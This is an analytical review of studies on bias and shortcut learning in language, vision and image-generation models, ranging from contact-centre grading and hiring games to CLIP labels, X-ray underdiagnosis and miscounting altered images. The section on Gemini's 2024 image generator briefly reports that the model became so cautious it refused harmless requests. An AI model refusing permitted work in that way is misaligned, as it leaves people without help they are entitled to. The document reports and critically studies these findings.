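A model that changes its verdict when a researcher changes a name might have done so even if the name had stayed the same. To check for this, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) ran their models several times on unchanged text before testing them for bias (*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*).

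Contact centres increasingly use language models to grade employees' calls, and the grades can affect pay and promotion. Researchers at Observe.AI, which sells software to such centres, tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer, and wrote coaching notes. The researchers then changed one detail about the employee, the customer or the style of the conversation, and counted how often the yes-or-no answers changed.

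| What the researchers changed | Average share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 3.8% |
| Employee's name, to suggest another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Employee's name, to suggest another religion | 6.3% |
| Employee's name and pronouns, to change gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Name and religious expressions, such as "God bless" | 9.2% |
| Name and cultural cues, such as a word of Spanish | 9.7% |
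| Notes from past coaching | 16.4% |

Two models can flip their verdicts equally often without being equally unfair, because some flips may be random. DeepSeek-R1 flipped 10.9% of its verdicts on average across all the changes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped 10.6%. In repeated runs with nothing changed, DeepSeek-R1 still flipped 9.0%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped none. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's flips could therefore be random, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku was reacting to the changes. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts need averaging over several runs, but averaging wouldn't make Claude 3.5 Haiku any fairer.

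The table doesn't fully support Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' conclusion that flips above the random level are fairness violations. Changing an employee's name to suggest another ethnicity flipped slightly fewer verdicts than changing how politely the employee spoke. Much of the effect of names could therefore come from a general sensitivity to small edits, and changing a name within one group, such as Greg to Brad, would have been a better baseline. The flip rate also counts changes in both directions, so it can't show whether any group gets worse grades overall.

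The larger effect of cultural cues deserves more attention, because a real employee's speech contains such cues even when the employer hides the name. This effect fits what Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect. But adding expressions also changes the transcript more than swapping a name does. Claude 4 Sonnet checked whether each edit preserved the meaning and rejected 20% of the edits for ethnicity and religion. People who checked the remaining edits with language cues judged 98% equivalent to the originals.

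Claude 4 Sonnet also had the lowest flip rate, at 5.4%. This may be partly because it checked the edits. If it rejected edits that it interpreted differently from the originals, the remaining edits would be the ones least likely to change its own verdicts.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of stability. Four models that answered 79% to 83% of the original questions correctly flipped between 6.3% and 10.9% of their verdicts. Telling models to be fair lowered the flip rate in seven of the eight models tested, by at most 4.2 percentage points. The largest effects came from old coaching notes, which have nothing to do with group membership. An employee with a bad record may find it hard to get a good grade even for a good call.

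### Loans and models that reason

Lending raises the same problem of random variation. In *FINTRUST*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models records from a German credit dataset and asked them to predict whether loan applicants would default. They changed each applicant's age, gender or race and checked whether the prediction changed. They report that reasoning models performed significantly worse, and suggest that the extra reasoning brings in irrelevant personal details.

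This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper also classifies the two best models in its test, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, as reasoning models. Both had further training on financial material, which may have helped, but their results show that reasoning doesn't have to make a model unfair.

Random variation might explain some of the instability in the others. Hu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0.8 where they could, and their scoring doesn't subtract the changes that would occur on a repeated run. One of their reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, often contradicted itself on identical text in the contact-centre study. A model could also score well on stability by predicting "no default" for nearly everyone. Hu and colleagues partly guard against this by recording whether each stable answer was also correct.

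### Stereotypes about groups that don't exist

A model can also form new stereotypes from its own experience. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had previously given to people. The player fills 40 jobs in an imaginary town. Each job, such as lawyer, doctor, childcare aide or janitor, has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player picks one and earns a point if that person turns out to be a good fit. In the main version, applicants from every group have a 90% chance of success in every job.

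*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a study of 15 models by Wu and colleagues, who measured how much hiring decisions separated groups into different kinds of jobs. Their index rises as each group ends up in its own kind of job. Random hiring would score about 0.25, human players scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most.

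This can happen even if the player starts without prejudice. Suppose a player starts by assuming that any success rate is equally likely, so its estimate for each group is 1/2. If it hires a Tufa lawyer who succeeds, its estimate for Tufa lawyers rises to 2/3, while its estimate for the other groups stays at 1/2. A player who always picks the highest estimate will then hire another Tufa, and because Tufa lawyers succeed 90% of the time, it will seldom have a reason to try anyone else. Whichever group happens to succeed first can therefore keep being hired for that kind of job.

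If the success rate is only 10%, most first hires fail and the player moves on to other groups. Wu and colleagues found that this lower rate reduced the separation. The score of GPT-4o, the fairest model at that rate, fell to the level of random hiring. But when the researchers used more realistic rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's score rose back to 0.82.

Asking the models to be fair helped only a little. A bonus for variety worked far better and brought almost all the models below the level of random hiring, probably largely because of the bonus's size. Every hiring strategy earns an average of 36 points in the main game, because everyone is equally likely to succeed. The bonus for each hire is 1 divided by one more than the number of people from that group already hired for that kind of job. With ten openings for each of the four kinds of job, filling each kind from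 a single group would add about 12 points, while spreading the jobs evenly would add about 27, so variety became the best strategy. Wu and colleagues warn that if groups really do differ in their success rates, for example because of education, a similar bonus could reduce the number of successful hires.

Real applicants also have attributes other than their group. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the separation by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for adding hair colour and tattoo shape. Some models still relied on ethnicity. This kind of bias can arise only if the system has access to the results of its earlier decisions, as an agent that keeps a record of past hires does. A model that is given each résumé in a new conversation can't learn that the last Tufa lawyer did well.

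### How well do benchmark scores predict real use?

Wu and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence against relying on standard bias tests. Newer and more capable models did better on tests such as BBQ but separated the invented groups more in the hiring game. Someone who chose a hiring agent by its BBQ score might well have picked one of the worst models for the game. This is probably because BBQ rewards models for not guessing when they have no evidence, whereas in the hiring game they have a little evidence and make too much of it.

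BBQ is still useful. A model that assumes the grandfather can't use a phone has a fault that matters in a chatbot, and the improvement since 2022 is real. But a good score isn't evidence about tasks that work differently. The same is true of the newer tests, since a low score in the hiring game wouldn't show that a model grades phone calls fairly.

The studies also vary in how realistic they are. The contact-centre study used real calls with invented changes, Karvonen and Marks used realistic prompts in a simulated hiring process, and Wu and colleagues used a deliberately artificial game. None of the three followed what happened to real applicants or employees after a model judged them. Bommasani and colleagues had real hiring data, but the software they studied wasn't a large pretrained model.

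A company can test its system for bias using its own documents. It would need to compare repeated runs, swaps within a group and swaps between groups, and record which way each decision moved. If swaps within a group flip 3.8% of decisions and swaps between groups flip 6.0%, the company needs about 1,500 comparisons for each kind of swap to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

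## Do vision models and image generators treat people differently by group?

Vision models also treat groups differently in many tests, and the kind of harm depends on what the model does. CLIP can attach an insulting label to a face, a detector can fail to find a pedestrian, a medical model can miss a disease, and an image generator can leave a group out of its pictures.

### The labels CLIP gives to faces

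OpenAI audited CLIP for bias in 2021, the year it released the model. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the best match from a list of labels. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had it classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The list had 14 ordinary labels, one for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders, plus four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

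| Share of faces given | Black | White | Indian | Middle Eastern | Latino | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crime label | 16.4% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 19.7% | 10.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| A non-human label | 14.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The two rows add up to 30.8% for Black faces and 30.4% for white faces. A test that counted all seven offensive labels together would have shown almost no difference between these groups, even though CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces more than twice as often as to white faces. CLIP also gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

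The list of labels had a large effect. CLIP put 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 under one of the seven offensive labels, but only 14.7% once the researchers added the label "child". For people in their thirties, the figure barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The new label gave CLIP a better match for young faces but didn't remove any association from the model. People who build products on CLIP write the labels, so they have some control over this kind of harm.

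The probability cut-off for accepting a label also matters. For photographs of members of Congress, the most probable job labels for both men and women were ones like "lawmaker" and "legislator". When Agarwal and colleagues also accepted much less probable labels, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) criticised the first CLIP audits for covering few tasks and datasets. Those audits are also old, and few products would include "gorilla" among the possible labels for a face.

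### When CLIP chooses the training data

CLIP's biases can also spread to other models, because developers use it to select training data. For the LAION and DataComp collections, they used CLIP to score how well each web image matched its caption, then discarded the poor matches. Stable Diffusion learned from data filtered this way.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, keeping the 30% that matched best. They used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender of the person in about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share of the images fell only from about 41% to 38%.

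The filter worked against women and minorities in some cases but not others. It kept young women more often than young men, but older women less often than older men. It kept images that resembled Black people at the highest rate and those that resembled Asian people at the lowest. It was less likely to keep captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" than captions that mentioned other identities. The filter kept 48% of English captions, which would raise their share of the collection from 36% to about 57%.

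Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a group that is already rare loses the most. The term fits their results for women and non-Western languages, but not for Black faces. They also note that the differences may come from the websites, since captions are more accurate on some sites than on others.

They didn't train new models on the filtered data, so they couldn't measure the effect on a finished model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives some evidence about how bias passes from data to model. Almost all the crime-related words in LAION-400M appeared more often in captions for men, and CLIP also associated those words more with men. But across crime words and personality traits, bias in the data correlated only weakly with bias in the model, so counting words in captions wouldn't be enough to predict how biased the model will be.

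### Finding and outlining people

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark from Meta for several kinds of vision model. Trained reviewers annotated 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. They drew a box around each person, chose one of 52 roles, such as nurse or guitarist, and recorded the person's apparent skin tone, gender presentation, age group and hair type. A model's disparity is its recall for one group minus its recall for another, where recall is the share of people it correctly finds or labels.

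CLIP recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when they looked female, and nurses 12.9 points more often. It recognised gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked male. These are among the largest gaps across the 52 roles, so chance has probably inflated them, especially for roles with few photographs.

For detection, the model has to draw a box around each person. Gustafson and colleagues compared the model's box $A$ with the reviewer's box $B$ by their overlap:

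$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}.$$

They tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on people across a ten-step scale of skin tones.

| Overlap needed to count as found | Lightest skin tone | Darkest skin tone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 96.5% | 1.9 points |
| 0.75 | 85.0% | 80.4% | 4.6 points |

The gap is wider under the stricter standard, which suggests that the detector mostly found people with dark skin but drew less exact boxes around them. The first row may still matter more for safety, because the detector missed 3.5% of the people with the darkest skin, more than twice the 1.6% it missed among those with the lightest.

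The detector's skin-tone gap varied with hair type. Under the stricter standard, it found 94.8% of lighter-skinned people with dreadlocks and 85.7% of darker-skinned people with them. Among people with straight hair, it did slightly better on those with darker skin. The photographs may also differ in lighting or crowding, so the gaps don't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors.

The gender gap was smaller for segmentation. On the same set of people, a related model, Mask R-CNN, found men 3.3 points more often than women when it drew boxes and 1.7 points more often when it traced outlines. Age gaps were larger but went in both directions. A third model, Detic, was much better at finding young backpackers than old ones, but the reverse was true for trumpeters.

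Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are small by current standards and were trained on far less data than the large pretrained models. FACET is also a poor test for SAM because its photographs come from the collection Meta built to train SAM.

### Missed diseases in chest X-rays

In medicine, the most serious error is often to call a sick person healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that X-ray classifiers trained on disease labels made this error more often for under-served groups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, looked for the same problem in models trained on radiologists' reports. They mainly tested CheXzero, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on X-rays and reports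 from a Boston hospital.

The researchers used about 859,000 X-rays from five datasets, collected in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. All five record sex and age, but only two record race. For each disease, they compared the share of cases the model missed across groups.

On 666 X-rays also read by three radiologists, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists, or more accurate, at detecting three conditions. But its rate of missed diagnoses varied much more between groups than theirs did. The reported P values for these differences, as small as $10^{-206}$, imply far more certainty than 666 X-rays can support. The test probably compared 1,000 resampled versions of the same data, and more resampling would shrink the P values without adding any patients. Three radiologists are also a small sample of the profession.

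In the Boston data, CheXzero was more likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient was female, Black or aged 18 to 40. It made this error more often for Black women than for women or Black patients as a whole. The error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

The groups with more missed diseases also had fewer false alarms. This happens when a model gives some groups lower disease scores overall but applies one cut-off to everyone. Young patients are ill less often, so different base rates may explain part of the age gap, as in the earlier hiring example. A lower cut-off for young patients would catch more disease but also cause more false alarms.

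Yang and colleagues also examined 48 findings in the Spanish data, and 31 had a gap of more than 5 points between men and women. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, the gap between the youngest adults and the oldest patients was 100 points. However, only 163 X-rays showed this tube, and only about 14 of those would come from people aged 18 to 40 if the patients had the same mix of ages as the whole dataset.

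CheXzero's internal features also contain a lot of demographic information about the patient. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those features to predict whether a patient was Black. Given one Black patient and one non-Black patient, it gave the Black patient the higher score 78% of the time, while radiologists looking at the same X-rays did barely better than guessing. This doesn't show that CheXzero uses the information when it diagnoses disease.

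Learning from reports instead of labels isn't clearly better or worse for fairness. A conventional model with similar accuracy had larger gaps than CheXzero on new X-rays from the Boston hospital, but generally smaller gaps on X-rays from elsewhere.

The evidence on newer general-purpose models is weaker. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. In ten instances, one of the four racial groups had significantly lower accuracy, and in four of those it was Black patients. If all four groups were equally likely to have the lower accuracy, a given group would have it in at least four of ten instances about 22% of the time. None of the differences was significant when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

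### How researchers score image generators

To test an image generator for gender bias, researchers ask for pictures of, say, a nurse without mentioning gender and count how many show men. An early study described in *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined more than 15,000 pictures from DALL-E 2 for bias in who appeared in which job. It also found that women in female-dominated jobs smiled and tilted their heads down more often than men did.

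Researchers can compare the share of men with 50% or with the real workforce. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, combined the two. If $p_M$ is the share of men in the pictures and $p_L$ their share of the workforce, then

$$\text{amplification}=\left(\frac{p_M-0.5}{p_L-0.5}-1\right)\times100\%.$$

A generator that matches the workforce scores 0, and one that always shows equal numbers of men and women scores −100%. The formula is unreliable for nearly balanced jobs because it turns small differences into large scores. If 51% of workers and 55% of the people in the pictures are men, amplification is 400%. Contreras therefore used the formula only for jobs dominated by men or by women, and averaged the results for the two groups.

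The test used 75 prompts, 25 for each type of job, and each generator made one picture per prompt. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the test.

| | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men in balanced jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% | 0 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% | +44% |
| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% | +26% |
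| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | +20% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 38% | −59% |
| All 13 generators | 93% | 68% | 23% | |

The overall share of men in a generator's pictures is a poor measure of stereotyping. Men made up 46.7% of Gen-4's pictures, but it had the strongest stereotypes of all 13 generators. Nova Canvas had a similar share and the weakest stereotypes. Small differences between generators mean little, because each cell has 25 pictures and one picture changes its result by four percentage points.

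On average, the generators showed too many men in all three types of job, and the excess was largest in the gender-balanced ones. Contreras writes that they showed too few men in jobs that women dominate, but men appeared in an average of 22.5% of those pictures and hold 17.0% of those jobs. Unlike the image generators, the language models that Zheng and colleagues asked to invent a chief executive leaned toward women.

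### Whether newer generators are fairer

For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In one version, 22% of the social workers pictured were women, compared with 82% of social workers in the US workforce.

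Whether the claim in their title holds depends on the standard of comparison. The newest version was no better than the oldest in average distance from an even split (29.1 points versus 28.9). But the average shortfall of women compared with the workforce shrank from 27.1 points to 20.4. The newest version drew more women as teachers and social workers, which matches the workforce better but, past a certain point, is further from an even split. None of these versions is recent, so the study provides little evidence about current commercial generators.

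The workforce figures also depend on which country is chosen. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared images from five generators with German employment statistics. It also collected people's judgements of the images, which agreed only partly with the usual automatic measures.

The prompt's wording can matter as much as the model version. Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named a job and in 65.7% when it described the work instead, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), which covered 67 jobs.

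In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave two newer commercial generators four prompts that mention no job, including "a person" and "someone", 400 times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, while GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99.2% of pictures of "a human being" but only 27.5% of pictures of "someone". Face-analysis software classified about 96% of the people from both generators as white.

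Image generators can also differ in how they portray each group, which counting people doesn't measure. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators for people from 14 racial, ethnic and national groups without mentioning their looks. They scored the faces with software trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. On both main measures, every generator's white faces scored higher on average than its Black and Nigerian faces.

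To check whether the software itself favoured white faces, the researchers also ran it on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces in these photographs was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations on the two measures, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for the generated faces. Bias in the software is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though its scores agreed only moderately with people's ratings. In a simulated hiring exercise with 570 people, seeing attractive generated faces lowered participants' ratings of real candidates.

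### Variety in the wrong place: Gemini in 2024

Making a generator's pictures more varied can also make them inaccurate. Google added image generation to its Gemini app in February 2024 and paused all pictures of people within about three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) reported complaints that Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse to draw white people. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive.

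Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tried to make the app show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where variety would plainly be wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

A prompt for a doctor leaves race and gender open, but a prompt for a German soldier in 1943 mostly doesn't. An image generator that varied race and gender for every prompt would do well on the job tests described above but would depict history inaccurately. A fair test needs both kinds of prompt, just as the question sets on difference awareness include both justified and unjustified distinctions between groups.

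Google's later generator had the opposite problem in Balestrio's test, where the software classified none of the generator's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. This was a different model, and Balestrio used it through a programming interface rather than the app, so the result doesn't show what Google changed after 2024.

### Who decides what group a person belongs to?

Most of these studies rely on viewers or software to guess a person's group, and the guess can be wrong. For photographs of real people, the guessed gender may differ from the one the person would state. This is less of a problem for generated pictures, because an invented person has no identity apart from how they look, although viewers can still disagree about which group the person appears to belong to.

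Gustafson and colleagues therefore recorded "perceived" attributes and left out race. Three reviewers judged each person's skin tone, and each reviewer could choose several neighbouring shades because lighting changes how skin looks. The reviewers, who came from six countries, could also answer that they couldn't tell, so 37% of the people have an "unknown" label for skin tone. Only 95 people have a label outside male and female, which is too few for firm conclusions.

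Random mistakes in assigning people to groups usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and reviewers put 10% of each in the wrong one, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 8. Mistakes related to the subject of the test are worse. Software that treats a hard hat as a sign that someone is a man will count some female builders as men, so the test will overstate the stereotype.

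Gupta and Brown checked their software by hand on 50 pictures and agreed with it on 48. With so few pictures, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. Even if every error had labeled a woman as a man, men would still make up about 63% of the pictures overall. But 50 pictures spread over 20 jobs are too few to rule out a serious error in any single job.

Balestrio measured skin colour separately, after correcting for lighting and masking out the eyes and lips. The Gemini pictures averaged between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt, near the middle of a ten-step scale. The software may therefore have classified some people with medium skin as white, though Balestrio also found that make-up made women's skin measure darker. The near absence of Black people is a safer finding than the figure of 96% white.

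Alvero and colleagues avoided guessing a face's group by using the group named in the prompt. However, a viewer might not see a face as Nigerian or Korean even if the prompt asked for one. Yang and colleagues had hospital records, in which patients had mostly stated their own race or a doctor had entered it. These records contain mistakes, but they are far more reliable than judging race from an X-ray, which even experienced radiologists could hardly do.

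## Do the models decide by the right features or by shortcuts?

As the turtle photographs illustrated, a model that relies on a shortcut can be as accurate as one that doesn't. Researchers have used both photographs and text to test whether real models rely on shortcuts.

### Why observation isn't enough

Suppose a model has to tell polar bears from brown bears. The place where a photographer goes affects both which bear turns up and what is behind it, because the Arctic has polar bears and snow, while a forest has brown bears and grass. A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. With $U$ for the place, $B$ for the background, $Y$ for the species and $S$ for the animal's shape, the diagram is

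$$B \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S.$$

The background and the species are correlated only because they have a common cause, the place, which is hidden if the image collection doesn't record it. No arrow joins the background to the species, since snow doesn't make a bear a polar bear. The model's answer, $\hat{Y}$, has an arrow from $S$ if the model uses the shape and an arrow from $B$ if it uses the background. A test for shortcuts is meant to show whether the arrow from $B$ to $\hat{Y}$ exists.

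If every polar bear in a collection stood on snow and every brown bear on grass, a model that used only the background would give the same answers as one that used only the bear's shape, and testing them on more such photographs would not distinguish them. Real collections contain exceptions, but where a bear is photographed affects more than the background. A polar bear on grass may also be thinner, dirtier or further from the camera, so if a model gets that photograph wrong, the grass may not be the reason.

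An intervention, such as replacing the snow behind a particular bear with grass, solves this problem. It removes the arrow from $U$ to $B$ and leaves the bear unchanged, so changing the background must have caused any change in the model's answer.

### CLIP and the backgrounds of animals

For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the background on which one version of CLIP did best and the one on which it did worst. That version recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

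Choosing the backgrounds this way guarantees a gap for that version of CLIP, so the results for other models are better evidence.

| Model | Training images | Usual background | Unusual background | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 400 million from LAION | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, base size | 2 billion from LAION | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, base size | 2 billion, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
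| CLIP, large | 2 billion from LAION | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, large | 1 billion, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP, largest | 2 billion from LAION | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ImageNet classifier, base size | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Five times as much data from the same source barely changed the gap. Larger models and better-filtered data both reduced it. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that both reductions remain after adjusting for the models' general accuracy.

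They also conclude that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are less affected by these backgrounds than CLIP is. This comparison is less convincing, because they chose the animals and backgrounds based on CLIP's failures, and the classifiers had trained on labelled photographs of the same kinds of animal. Some classifiers also did badly, including ResNet-50, which lost 15.4 points.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also proved that learning from captions doesn't prevent shortcuts in a simplified version of CLIP. In their model, each image has an animal feature with mean $y$ (the species, 1 or −1) and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a background feature with mean $\mu a$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The background sign $a$ equals $y$ in a share $p$ of the training images. When $p$ is close to 1 and the background signal is strong enough, the error rate on images with the wrong background is at least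 $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\tau^2}}.$$

For example, if $\sigma=1$, $\tau=0.5$, $\mu=2$ and $p$ is almost 1, then $\kappa=-1/2.5=-0.4$. The model then misclassifies at least 66% of the images with the wrong background, while a similar formula shows that it classifies at least 98% correctly when the background fits. The proof assumes that the background signal is stronger and less noisy than the animal's. It shows how a shortcut can arise but doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is in the real CLIP model.

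### How much of the gap comes from the background?

The wildlife test only selects photographs, so the animals on unusual backgrounds may themselves be harder to recognise. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey. For a large CLIP model, this shrank the accuracy gap from 15.0 points to 8.5, so over half of the gap remained without the original backgrounds.

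Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, blocked parts of each image inside CLIP to see which parts its answer depended on. They attributed to the background 6.2% of the errors on images with usual backgrounds and 7.3% of the errors on images with unusual ones. The overall error rates were 32.1% and 46.6%, so the background errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

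That figure is probably too low, because it doesn't count the help that a usual background gives. Suppose CLIP needs both the bear's shape and the snow to recognise a polar bear. On grass, it may rely only on the bear's features and misclassify the image. This method would then attribute the error to those features, even though CLIP would have been right on snow.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi used an image generator to put objects from each of 33 ImageNet categories on 20 new backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but the loss ranged from little or none in some categories to more than 50 points in others. The generator may have caused some of the loss by changing the objects or making the pictures look unnatural.

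An older test avoids much of this problem by using the same birds on both kinds of background. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP clearly uses backgrounds, but the 20-point gaps in the wildlife test are a poor measure of how much it relies on them.

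CLIP has weaknesses besides backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 failures, including confusion over words with two meanings, such as "crane", and answers based on writing in the picture. CLIP handled misleading visual clues better than simple classifiers did, but it was much worse with ambiguous words and writing in pictures.

### Dogs with five legs

Models that answer questions in words can take a different shortcut by recognising a familiar object and giving the usual answer. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They made 1,392 images of seven kinds, most of them altered so that the usual answer was wrong, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked neutral questions such as "How many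 legs does this animal have?"

| Subject | Alteration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Logos | Changed stripes, circles or other details | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Some altered to reverse the well-known answer | 50.9% |
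| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Average of the seven | | 17.05% |

All five models scored 100% on unaltered images. On the altered test, 75.7% of answers matched the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted.

The average of 17.05% slightly overstates how well the models did because it includes optical illusions, which were yes-or-no questions and some of which were unaltered. The models got 78.0% of the original illusions right and 23.7% of the altered ones. They averaged 11.4% on the other six subjects.

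The perfect score on unaltered images also doesn't prove that the models can count, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs. Some of the test would be hard even for a model that didn't use this shortcut, since one extra line on a Go board is easy to miss. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, though they could count animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

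Removing the background, or changing it to make the object harder to recognise, more than doubled accuracy, from 17.05% to 38.14%. The share of expected wrong answers fell by 40.6 points, about twice the gain in accuracy, while the share of other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. Without the familiar setting, the models relied less on the usual answer but often miscounted.

On a subset of questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to "overthinking", but they observed the length of the reasoning and did not control it. A difficult picture may cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. Testing their explanation would require varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

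Giving o4-mini tools to crop and enlarge images raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, partly because it used the tools on just 30% of the questions.

### Have newer models improved?

GPT-5.2 does better than GPT-4.1 on some of the same altered images. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), it was right about 35.7% of the altered game boards and 33.1% of the altered logos, compared with 0.0% and 12.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 still gave the expected wrong answer for 56.5% of the boards and 63.8% of the logos.

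The effect also varies by subject. On the counting questions in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of the unaltered images and 15.1% of the altered ones. On medical images, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 31.5%. On industrial images, its accuracy was higher for the altered versions (85.1%) than for the originals (72.6%), so models don't always favour the usual answer.

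The broadest recent test is *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026). It has 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the numbers are small, to keep the counting easy. *CounterCount* tests 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions.

| | Usual number | Altered number |
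|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, the best open model | not given separately | 64.6% |

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong number for 11.4%. If poor counting were the whole problem, the errors would be more evenly spread. Open-ended questions gave similar results, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the drop.

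The 49.5% average isn't evidence of progress from the 17.05% that Vo and colleagues found, because the images are different and many are easier. The comparison with people also favors people, because each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people who saw the image for a few seconds. If each person were independently right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

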